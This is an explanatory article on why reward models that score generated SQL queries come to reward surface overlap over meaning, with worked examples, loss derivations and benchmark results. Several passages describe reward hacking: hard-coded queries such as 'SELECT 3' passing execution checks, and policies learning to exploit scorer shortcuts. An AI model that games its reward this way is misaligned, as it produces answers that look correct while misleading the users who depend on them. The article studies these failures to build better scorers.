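# How reward models for generated SQL come to reward surface overlap instead of correct meaning

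## How generated queries are scored, and what a shortcut is

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Someone types a question, a language model writes the query, and the database returns rows, so people who do not program can look up data on sales, patients or students. Many generated queries run without error but answer a different question from the one the person asked. Developers therefore add a scorer, which gives each generated query a number meant to reflect whether it is correct. Some scorers are fixed rules, and others are reward models, which developers train on examples of right and wrong queries.

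A reward model learns to use whatever separates correct queries from incorrect ones in its training data. That may be something easy to find in the text rather than the query's meaning, such as a value copied from the question, a column whose name matches a word in the question, or a join that is common in the training data. Few published experiments isolate these features in a trained SQL reward model, so the evidence comes partly from direct measurement and partly from inference based on related results.

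### One question and five queries

A database's schema is its set of tables and columns, with their names and the links between them. Suppose a college keeps three tables, with these rows:

```
students(id, name, sex_cd)
    (1, Ana, F)  (2, Beth, F)  (3, Chloe, F)  (4, David, M)
enrollment(student_id, course_id)
    (1, 101)  (1, 102)  (2, 101)  (3, 102)  (4, 101)
class_report(course_id, female_students)
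    (101, 2)  (102, 2)
```

Someone asks, "How many female students are enrolled?" The question comes from Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*; the tables are fictitious. Three women take courses, and one of them, Ana, takes two. The answer is 3, and this query finds it:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT id)
FROM students JOIN enrollment ON student_id = id
WHERE sex_cd = 'F'
```

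The join pairs each student with each of her enrollment rows, so Ana appears twice. The WHERE clause keeps the rows that match the literal 'F' (a fixed value written into the query), and COUNT(DISTINCT id) counts each student once.

Three wrong queries look at least as good as the correct one at a glance. The first matches the correct query except that it filters on `sex_cd = 'female'`, the word used in the question. No row holds that value, so the count is 0. The second runs `SELECT SUM(female_students) FROM class_report`, because the column name seems to match the question exactly. It adds up the women in each course, so it counts Ana twice and returns 4. The third has the correct join and filter but ends in `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows instead of people and also returns 4. A join with `COUNT(*)` is correct for many "how many" questions, such as how many concerts each stadium held, but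 it fails here only because Ana takes two courses.

Surface overlap is the name for what makes these queries attractive: shared names, literals or word sequences between a candidate (a generated query awaiting a score) and some other text. Which other text matters a good deal. A candidate can overlap with the reference query, the human-written query that a dataset treats as the right answer, or it can overlap with the question and the schema. The table below measures both for the queries above, plus a second correct one that avoids the join:

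```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students
WHERE sex_cd = 'F' AND id IN (SELECT student_id FROM enrollment)
```

The reference query has 16 tokens, counting keywords, names, operators and literals but not brackets. The question has three content words, "female", "students" and "enrolled", and "enrollment" counts as a match for "enrolled".

| Candidate | Returns | Tokens shared with the reference (of 16) | Question words shared (of 3) |
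|---|---|---|---|
| Reference query | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Correct query with IN | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Join with 'female' | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Join with COUNT(*) | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| SUM(female_students) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Scoring by overlap with the reference ranks two wrong queries above a correct one, though it does rank the SUM query low. Scoring by overlap with the question does worse, because it ranks the 'female' query first and does not separate the other two wrong queries from the correct ones.

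### What each kind of scorer has to go on

Most of the evidence about scorers comes from two collections of questions. In *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) published 10,181 questions over 200 databases, with every test question about a database not used in training. They also rewrote abbreviated column names as ordinary words by hand, so that "stu_id" became "student id". In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases from 37 professional fields and keeps the untidy values of real tables. People answered 92.96% of BIRD's test questions correctly, and Google's Gemini-SQL2 has since reached 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

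Both percentages come from execution match, the simplest scorer. It runs the candidate and the reference query on the same database and gives 1 if they return the same rows and 0 if they do not. Copying words cannot raise the score, and all three wrong queries above get 0. But, as Nair and colleagues point out, a query with perfect structure and one wrong literal gets the same 0 as complete nonsense. Execution match can also give false positives, which are wrong queries that a scorer rates as correct, because the result depends on what the database contains. For example, a query that counts the women in students and never looks at enrollment passes in the college database, where it returns 3 because every woman takes a course. *Graph-Reward-SQL* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a model was asked for singers aged 34 or older and wrote "age > 34". The query still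 returned the right rows because the singers in the table were 32, 35 and 45. Zhong, Yu and Klein proposed a stricter version in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020), which runs both queries on many altered copies of the database. For one of Spider's databases, it uses 412 databases in all.

Other fixed rules compare the candidate's text with the reference's. Some count shared word sequences, and others compare syntax trees. One such rule, exact matching, came with Spider. It splits both queries into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so column order does not matter. It ignores literals, so the 'female' query matches the reference perfectly. The correct query with IN fails because its clauses differ. Yu and colleagues recognised that exact matching rejects correct queries with unfamiliar structure, and suggested using it alongside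 execution match. Some developers now include this kind of overlap in training rewards. Reasoning-SQL, for instance, uses a weighted sum of execution match, correct choice of tables and columns, shared word sequences, valid syntax and a language model's verdict.

A trained model can also compare the generated query with the reference. Weng and colleagues built a scorer that first translates both queries into graphs of database operations, such as join and filter, which removes many differences of wording. A small neural network of about 4 million parameters then turns each graph into a vector, and the distance between the vectors sets the score. They trained it on pairs of queries labelled as equivalent or not. When an early version did badly in reinforcement learning, they looked through its mistakes and added 3,397 pairs, including 1,094 that differ in a comparison operator, such as > instead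 of >=. None of the seven kinds of added pair changes a literal, so the additions don't directly teach the model the difference between 'F' and 'female'.

All of these scorers need a reference query, and in ordinary use there isn't one: nobody has written the right answer to a question that a registrar has only just typed. This is the main reason to train a reward model that takes only the question, the schema and the candidate. Most such models are outcome reward models, which score the finished query and not the steps that led to it. Developers commonly train them on pairs, one correct query y⁺ and one wrong query y⁻ for the same question x, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

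−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where r is the score and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. Nothing in it specifies what the gap should rest on. Others train the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a candidate is correct and take the probability of "Yes" as the score, as Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, do.

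In the college example, the schema gives such a model a column called sex_cd. Unless someone adds sample values, nothing in the input shows whether the column holds F, female or 2. A careful reader might guess from "_cd" that it holds a code, but the word "female" in the question suggests otherwise. The model has only these surface features to use in judging the literal.

An LLM judge is a general language model that is asked whether a candidate is correct without being trained for that task. It usually gets the same inputs, though some developers also give it query results. Its training covers a much wider range of database designs, but that does not supply the missing information.

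| Scorer | Inputs besides the candidate | Overlap that can sway the score |
|---|---|---|
| Execution match | Reference query, stored data | None |
| Overlap rules | Reference query | With the reference |
| Learned comparison | Reference query | With the reference |
| Reward model without a reference | Question, schema | With the question and schema |
| LLM judge | Question, schema, sometimes results | With the question and schema |

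An experiment on word overlap with the reference therefore gives only indirect evidence about a reward model that never receives a reference, and vice versa.

Researchers often compare scorers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The five college queries form six pairs of one correct and one wrong query. Scoring by tokens shared with the reference puts four of the six pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.67. Scoring by words shared with the question gives 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

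Weng and colleagues measured AUROC on query pairs with hand-checked labels. On pairs from Spider, a rule that compares syntax trees reached 0.83, a Bradley–Terry reward model 0.89, execution match 0.96 and their graph model 0.98. On pairs from BIRD, the figures were 0.80, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.94. The reward model was the only one of the four that did not use a reference. It still beat the syntax rule, but it fell well short of execution match. The comparison was not quite even, because the graph model had trained on Spider pairs of the same kind as the test pairs and the reward model was small, at 1.3 billion parameters. AUROC also measures only how often a scorer ranks a correct query above an incorrect one. A scorer could reach 0.89 through close analysis of the queries or by relying on features that usually accompany correctness.

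### Where the scores go

The simplest use is best-of-N, in which the model writes N candidates for a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. When Tritto and colleagues drew 32 candidates for each BIRD question, at least one was correct for 80.57% of the questions, while a single candidate was correct for 63.89%. A good scorer could therefore raise accuracy by up to about 17 percentage points, but a bad one can pick a wrong query even when a correct one is available. Given the five college queries, a scorer that counted question words would pick the one with 'female' and report that no women are enrolled.

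Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model itself. GRPO, the usual method for text-to-SQL according to Nair and colleagues, has the model under training, called the policy, write a group of candidates for each question. It then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and adjusts the policy to make candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Two further terms keep any one update small and hold the policy near its starting point.

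In a group made up of the reference query and the three wrong ones, execution match gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct query gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the reward is instead the share of question words, the 'female' query gets 1 and the other three get 2/3. The 'female' query now gets the advantage of +1.73, and the other three, including the correct one, get −0.58. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a reward gap of 1/3 has the same effect as the gap of 1 between right and wrong under execution match. A mild preference for a surface feature can therefore steer training strongly when nothing else separates the candidates in a group.

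A system can also use scores to decide whether to answer at all. It shows a result only if the query scores above a threshold, and otherwise asks the user to rephrase or passes the question to an analyst. Best-of-N needs only the right order among candidates for one question, but a threshold needs scores that are comparable across questions. A scorer that does little more than separate easy questions from hard ones might work tolerably well with a threshold, and might even have a fairly good AUROC when researchers pool all the questions, yet be useless for choosing between a query that uses 'F' and one that uses 'female'.

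### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. Ordinary testing would have missed this, because test scans drawn at random come from the same hospitals as the training scans. Passing such tests distinguishes a shortcut from overfitting, where a model fails even on new examples similar to its training data.

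For SQL scorers, a shortcut is a feature that predicts correctness in the training data but does not make a query correct. One likely shortcut is whether a literal in the query also appears in the question. Copying the literal is often right, since a question about Ana needs name = 'Ana'. If most training databases store values as people say them, a scorer can do well by favouring copied literals, but it will then favour 'female' even for a column that holds F. How often copying fails varies between datasets. Li and colleagues found that 70.1% of BIRD's questions need an explanation of stored values. For example, one database records a basketball center as pos = C. Spider's column names are plain words, so a scorer could similarly learn to favour queries whose column names match words in the question.

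We can only infer that a reward model trained on Spider uses this shortcut. The closest measurement in the Spider paper is of models that write queries. Yu and colleagues tested five of them twice, once with the same databases in training and testing and once with held-out databases. The exact-matching accuracy of TypeSQL, which used column names to label the words of the question, fell from 33.0% to 8.2%, the largest drop of the five. This is consistent with reliance on familiar names, but new databases also have different table structures and subjects, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

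Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) define shortcuts formally in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split a model's input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries none. They study the choice of optimisation algorithms, and applying their definition to SQL takes some care. The meaning of the query, the meaning of the question and the contents of the data together determine whether a query is correct. If a scorer had all three and the labels were right, surface overlap could add no information. Overlap becomes informative when the scorer cannot work out the meaning, when its input leaves out the data, or when the labels are wrong. At least one of these is true of most SQL reward models.

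Nobody can therefore identify a shortcut by looking at the feature alone. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reward models for chat, where length and formatting are the features usually suspected. A longer answer does no harm if the model still prefers it after the extra length is removed. The test is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. One such pair comes from renaming the column female_students to n_f throughout the college database and in the SUM query. The query keeps its meaning and is just as wrong, so if its score drops, the original name was raising the score.

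Two other problems produce similar symptoms. One is noisy labels, which are mistakes in the data. Suppose the annotator had written the COUNT(*) query as the reference. Execution match would then mark the correct query wrong and the incorrect SUM query right, because the SUM and COUNT(*) queries both return 4. Such mistakes are common. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset used for evaluation, though that count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. A scorer can learn a shortcut even from flawless labels if the examples happen to favour copied literals, and random label mistakes need not favour any feature. Mistakes are most dangerous when they consistently favour the same feature, as they would if hurried annotators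 often used COUNT(*) by mistake.

The other lookalike is a policy exploiting a gap in a fixed rule during training, with no learned scorer involved. For example, the query SELECT 3 reads no table but passes execution match on the college database. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) checked an execution reward that used one database and found that it gave full marks to every hard-coded answer they tried. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term reward hacking for the general case, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor results on that goal. A better rule fixes the SELECT 3 problem, because the fault is in the rule. A shortcut is instead part of what a reward model has learned, and it does damage even when no policy is training against the model, for instance each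 time it leads a best-of-N system to pick the wrong candidate. Once a policy does train against the model, it learns to exploit the shortcut too, in this case by writing 'female'.

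## Theory: why a learned scorer picks up surface features

Most SQL reward models learn from one of two losses. The Bradley–Terry loss, given above, compares a correct query with a wrong one. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for models that answer "Yes" or "No", takes one candidate at a time, with a label c that is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

−[ c log σ(s) + (1 − c) log(1 − σ(s)) ].

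Here s is the score, and σ(s) is the model's estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct.

A scorer with a single feature is enough to show how either loss comes to reward anything that goes with the labels. Let s = b + w·f, where f is 1 if the query's literal also appears in the question and 0 if it does not, b is a constant, and w is the weight that training sets. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is

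−average of (c − σ(s)) · f,

so training raises w for as long as candidates with a copied literal turn out correct more often than the model predicts. For the Bradley–Terry loss the slope is

−average of (1 − σ(s⁺ − s⁻)) · (f⁺ − f⁻),

where ⁺ and ⁻ mark the correct and the wrong query in a pair. Before training, when all scores are equal, this comes to minus half the gap between the share of correct queries that have the feature and the share of wrong queries that have it. A feature that is more common among correct queries therefore gains weight, whether it makes them correct or merely accompanies correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which works with general preference data, describes the surface cues that reward models exploit as ones that genuinely predict the preferred answer in training.

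*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one question leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. A feature of the question itself, such as its length, therefore cancels out of the pairwise loss. Under cross-entropy, question length gains weight if short questions are easier, so the scorer can end up mainly separating easy questions from hard ones. The pairwise loss avoids this, but it doesn't make scores comparable across questions either.

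### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 60% of candidates are correct, close to what Tritto and colleagues measured on BIRD. The other numbers in this example are invented. The training databases store values as people say them, and a copied literal appears in 90% of correct candidates and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, 54 are correct with a copied literal, 6 are correct without one, 24 are wrong with one and 16 are wrong without one. Then

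P(correct, given a copied literal) = 54 / (54 + 24) = 69%,

P(correct, given no copied literal) = 6 / (6 + 16) = 27%.

Cross-entropy is lowest when σ(s) equals these two percentages. The odds of being correct are 54/24 = 2.25 with the feature and 6/16 = 0.375 without it, and w is the logarithm of their ratio, ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The pairwise loss leads to the same weight. If we draw one correct and one wrong candidate at random, only the correct one has the feature in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and only the wrong one has it in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The other 58% are ties and have no effect on w. The loss is lowest when σ(w) = 36/42, which gives w = ln 6. The AUROC, which counts each tie as half, is 0.36 + 0.58/2 = 0.65.

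Now the same scorer ranks candidates for databases that store codes, as the college's sex_cd column does. Here a copied literal appears in only 20% of correct candidates (some filters still use names or years) and in 60% of wrong ones. In 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of pairs, only the correct candidate has the feature, and 44% of pairs are ties, so the AUROC falls to 0.08 + 0.22 = 0.30.

Best-of-N makes matters worse. Of 100 candidates on these databases, 36 have a copied literal, and only 12 of those are correct. Of the 64 without one, 48 are correct. With eight independent candidates, the chance that none has a copied literal is 0.64⁸, or 2.8%. In every other case the scorer picks a candidate that has one. Accuracy is therefore

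0.972 × 12/36 + 0.028 × 48/64 = 34.5%,

compared with 60% for a candidate picked at random.

| Candidates per question | Accuracy, values stored as spoken | Accuracy, values stored as codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 69% | 40% |
| 8 | 69% | 35% |

A developer who tested only on databases similar to those used in training would see a gain of nine percentage points and have no reason to suspect the scorer. The example exaggerates in two ways. Real candidates for the same question resemble each other, so eight of them offer less choice than eight independent ones. Real scorers also use many features, which is why measured losses on unseen databases (see the next section) can be much smaller.

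### When better features are available

If the scorer also has a feature that predicts correctness better, the copied literal might add no information. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out what weight a surface feature gets alongside features that determine quality. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In their simplified setting, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The Bradley–Terry loss reduces to the same regression when the score is a weighted sum of features, so the result also applies to reward models of that form.

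Take one core feature, which determines quality, and one surface feature. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average difference in each between the preferred and the rejected answer. Scale both so that the squared difference averages 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. When score gaps are small, Moya and colleagues' solution becomes

weight on the surface feature ∝ (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

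The surface feature can gain weight because it is more common in preferred answers (μ_s) or because it is correlated with the core feature (ρ). Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight is "generically" not zero. The exception is when μ_s = ρμ_c, meaning that the core feature fully accounts for the surface feature's advantage. A SQL scorer that could check whether a column contains a given literal might come close to this. A scorer given only the question and the schema lacks that core feature, so the copied literal keeps its whole advantage.

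Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help. Moya and colleagues split the error on new data into a part caused by having too few examples, which shrinks as the training set grows, and a part caused by the change in correlations, which does not. When they reversed the correlation between surface features and quality at test time for a small neural network, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post on the work. They also trained a small language model to choose between invented hotels, where details such as lobby size were correlated with quality during training but did not affect it. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels like those in training and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Because the researchers set the strength of the correlations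 themselves, these results confirm that the mechanism operates in neural networks but do not show how strong such correlations are in SQL data.

A model can rely on a surface feature even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label, another agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 more were pure noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly. When the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, although the first input still always equalled the label.

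Once a model classifies every training example correctly, its cross-entropy loss can still fall if the scores grow. Gradient descent then moves towards the solution that separates the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. This favours the shortcut, which is a large input and so needs only a small weight. To fit the 10% of examples where the shortcut fails, the model memorises their noise. This result doesn't show whether a copied literal counts as a "large" input inside a language model. But it does mean that adding stored values to a reward model's input makes the right feature available without ensuring that the model will rely on it.

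### What happens when a system optimises the score

A system that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for general instructions to a language model. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the 100,000 pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. They then chose answers by a smaller model's score and recorded the gold score. As they optimised harder for the smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

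For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-8 corresponds to d = 1.10. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection makes the answers worse. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

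Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra words no longer help. A SQL policy could similarly start copying words from the question into filters on columns that hold something else. The invented example does not show a rise followed by a fall, because its feature is either present or absent and cannot become more extreme. The effect of selection in that example depends only on the type of database. Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve fits methods such as DPO, and that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

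More training data allows more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that under a simplified model the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The predicted dependence on M fitted the results closely, though for the smallest reward models log M without the square root did about as well. Taken literally, the formula means that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The derivation doesn't assume the change in correlations that coded databases cause, so the ceiling applies even when the training data is representative.

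Reinforcement learning can also move in the wrong direction from the start. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 that is sometimes mistaken. The outcome depends on

J = P(reward 1, given a correct answer) − P(reward 1, given a wrong answer).

If J is positive, wrong answers disappear during training, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is negative, they replace the correct ones. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, accuracy switched from rising to falling at J = 0, as predicted. A reward that only checks for a copied literal has J = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on the invented training databases and J = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 on the coded ones.

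The prediction that accuracy will approach 100% when J is positive assumes that the two probabilities in J stay fixed, as they would if the reward made its mistakes at random. But a reward that relies on a shortcut makes the same mistake every time, and a policy can learn to trigger it. A policy that earns reward only for copied literals will learn to include one in every query. Correct and wrong queries then get the same reward, so J drops to zero and learning stops. If training has changed nothing else about the queries, accuracy ends at 69%.

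### Reward Error Sensitivity

J treats all wrong answers alike. In *Reward Blindness*, Nair and colleagues consider each type of error separately. They define the Reward Error Sensitivity of a reward R to an error type e as

RES(R, e) = | E[R, given e present] − E[R, given e absent] |,

the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it. For example, someone could add an unnecessary join to the class_report table to the correct college query. Each course has exactly one row there, so the answer is still 3 and execution match still gives 1. If such joins never change the result, and are equally common whether or not the rest of the query is right, execution match has an RES of zero for them.

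Their Reward Blindness theorem concerns the standard policy-gradient update, which averages (R − b)∇log π(q) over the policy's queries q. The gradient ∇log π(q) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make q more likely, and b is a baseline. The theorem is that if RES is zero and b is the average reward, then queries with the error and queries without it both have an average advantage of zero. If the two groups have the same average reward, that is also the overall average, so subtracting b leaves zero for both. A second result, an approximation for small learning rates, is that an error independent of everything else that affects the reward declines in proportion to RES.

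Nair and colleagues then simulated GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. They used no language model. The policy was two probabilities, a filter error rate starting at 0.3 and a join error rate starting at 0.2. Filter errors changed the query's result 90% of the time. When join errors never changed the result, execution match left their rate at 0.20 after 2,000 steps, while the filter error rate fell to 0.004. When 30% of join errors changed the result, execution match lowered their rate to 0.054 after 500 steps. Adding error detectors to the reward lowered it to 0.021, or to 0.033 when the detectors were unreliable.

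The simulation agrees with the theorem, but its design made other outcomes unlikely. It gives each error a separate probability, so learning to fix filters cannot affect joins. A language model produces both with the same parameters, and errors often occur together. Suppose 70% of queries have the right filter and extra joins never change the result. Extra joins appear in 30% of queries with the right filter and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 queries, 24 have an extra join and 21 of those earn the reward, an average of 0.875. The other 76 average 49/76, or 0.645. The RES is 0.23, and queries with the extra join have the higher average reward. If training corrected every filter and extra joins still appeared in 30% of queries with the right filter, the share of all queries with an extra join would rise from 24% to 30%.

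RES is an absolute value, so it hides the direction of such differences. If the error is defined as "the query is wrong", the copied-literal reward has an RES of 0.3 on the invented training databases and 0.4 on the coded ones, so it looks better on the coded databases, where it does harm. The signed difference is more useful for a learned scorer that may prefer the wrong query.

The theorem also covers only average advantage, which does not determine the update by itself. Suppose half of the queries with an extra join earn the reward, as do half of those without one. RES is then zero, but training still reinforces the particular queries that earned the reward. If the policy can easily repeat one that has an extra join, such joins may become more common. Random rewards are an extreme case, since their RES is zero for every error. Yet *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier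 reports of striking gains on mathematics problems after training with random rewards, and conflicting findings on whether GRPO's limit on update size explains them.

Nair and colleagues could only estimate RES for real queries. They used other researchers' published results from running 14 automatic error detectors on four text-to-SQL systems' answers to BIRD questions. Their estimates for execution match range from 0.08 for structural errors, such as unnecessary subqueries, to 0.52 for errors in filters. The error in the 'female' query is in a filter, so it is the type that execution match detects best. Adding partial rewards like those in Reasoning-SQL raises the estimates by only 0.02 to 0.13.

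These figures are rough. The formula for execution match is the accuracy of queries that a detector did not flag minus the accuracy of those it did. For unnecessary joins, this gives about 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24 for CHESS, the most accurate of the four systems, and about 0.15 for DIN-SQL, the least accurate. The paper lists 0.31. All four systems also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, without reinforcement learning. Their errors may therefore differ from those of a policy in training, and comparing the systems cannot test how a reward affects learning.

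Nair and colleagues acknowledge this and offer such a comparison only as a consistency check. They ranked error types by RES and by how much less often each type occurred in CHESS than in DIN-SQL. For four types the rankings nearly agreed, with a correlation of 0.95. Adding a fifth, incorrect use of GROUP BY, lowered the correlation to −0.05, because that error had the lowest RES and the largest drop, 97.6%. They think it dropped that much simply because CHESS writes GROUP BY less often.

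The practical proposal in *Reward Blindness* depends less on these estimates. Nine of the detectors need only the database, and together they find 45.5% to 59.6% of semantic errors in about 30 milliseconds per query. One of them checks for filters that match no rows, so it would catch the 'female' query without a reference.

### Which surface feature a model uses

This theory does not predict that a scorer will rely on the copied literal rather than another surface feature. Suppose that, in the training data, a query copies a literal exactly when it also uses a column whose name matches a word in the question. A scorer could then put the whole weight of ln 6 on the literal, put it all on the column name, or divide it between them, and both losses would be the same in all three cases. The choice would matter only on a database where some queries have one feature without the other. The same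 ambiguity affects methods that try to remove surface features during training, such as causal reward models.

Equally strong correlations can produce shortcuts of different strengths. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model that could search the web or run Python on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one run, every factual question carried a label resembling a web index entry. When they put that label on school mathematics problems, which need no search, the rate of searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. In other runs, they marked the mathematics problems with labels that suggested code. The correlation was just as strong, but putting these labels on factual questions caused little unnecessary use of Python.

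Yang and colleagues point to two differences. The model had become much better at the factual questions during training but had barely improved at mathematics, so it had a reliable habit of searching, which the label could trigger. The wording of the label also mattered. Code labels placed on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. These results concern a policy's choice of tools, so applying them to a SQL reward model takes some guesswork. They suggest that a column called female_students is a more likely shortcut than an equally predictive feature with no connection to the question's meaning, such as the order of two joined tables.

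## Tests of trained scorers on databases they have not seen

A reward model that favours copied literals or matching column names should rank candidate queries less accurately on databases where those features no longer correlate with correctness. Researchers check for this by testing the model on held-out databases, whose schemas and questions were not used in its training.

However, a drop in performance does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. A reward model also learns facts about the college database from its labelled queries, for instance that queries filtering on 'F' are correct and queries filtering on 'female' are wrong. These facts help the model score queries for the college database, but they are useless for a hospital database that records sex as 1 or 2.

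A scorer that merely lacks knowledge of a new database should drift towards guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the scorer relies on a shortcut that favours incorrect queries, AUROC should fall below 0.5, as it did in the invented example, where the copied literal lowered it from 0.65 to 0.30. Most test sets include both databases that store values as people say them and databases that store codes, so results for individual databases are more informative than totals.

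### Choosing among 32 candidates

Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2025) built GradeSQL, the best-documented SQL reward model, in three steps. First, OmniSQL-7B, a SQL-writing model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 32 candidate queries for each training question. The researchers then ran every candidate, discarded those that failed to run, and labelled the rest "Yes" if they returned the same rows as the reference query and "No" otherwise. Finally, they fine-tuned a language model on prompts that contained the schema, the question and one candidate, followed by the label, so that the model's probability of "Yes" could serve as the score.

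Their default training set for BIRD has 30,686 candidates. For each question, they kept equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, which removed every question whose candidates were all correct or all wrong. The question alone therefore doesn't predict the label, so learning which questions are easy doesn't help the model. This suits best-of-N, but it doesn't train the model to produce scores that are comparable across questions.

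Tritto and colleagues tested the reward model on the 1,534 questions of BIRD's development set, which uses different databases from the training set. They compared the model with majority voting, which groups the candidates by the rows they return and picks one from the largest group. The last column of the table shows the reward model's gain over a single candidate as a share of the largest possible gain.

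| Candidates per question | Majority vote | Reward model | At least one correct | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.89% | 63.89% | 63.89% | – |
| 2 | 64.41% | 66.04% | 68.84% | 43% |
| 4 | 65.32% | 67.34% | 72.82% | 39% |
| 8 | 66.95% | 68.51% | 76.14% | 38% |
| 16 | 66.95% | 68.77% | 78.49% | 33% |
| 32 | 66.95% | 68.90% | 80.57% | 30% |

Overall, what the reward model learned therefore helps more often than it hurts on new databases. With 32 candidates, it answered 30 more questions correctly than majority voting did. On Spider's test set, a version trained on Spider reached 87.47%, compared with 85.47% for voting. But Tritto and colleagues did not test the model on new questions about its training databases, so these figures do not show how much its performance dropped on databases it had not seen.

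These accuracies are low by current standards. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that ReViSQL-K2.6, using a majority vote over 16 samples, passed the human accuracy of 92.96% on a benchmark with expert-checked answers.

In Tritto and colleagues' figures, adding candidates widens the gap between the reward model's accuracy and the ceiling, which is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. Between 8 and 32 candidates, the ceiling rose by 4.4 percentage points (68 questions), while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points (6 questions). The paper nevertheless concludes that the reward model gets closer to the ceiling as the number of candidates grows.

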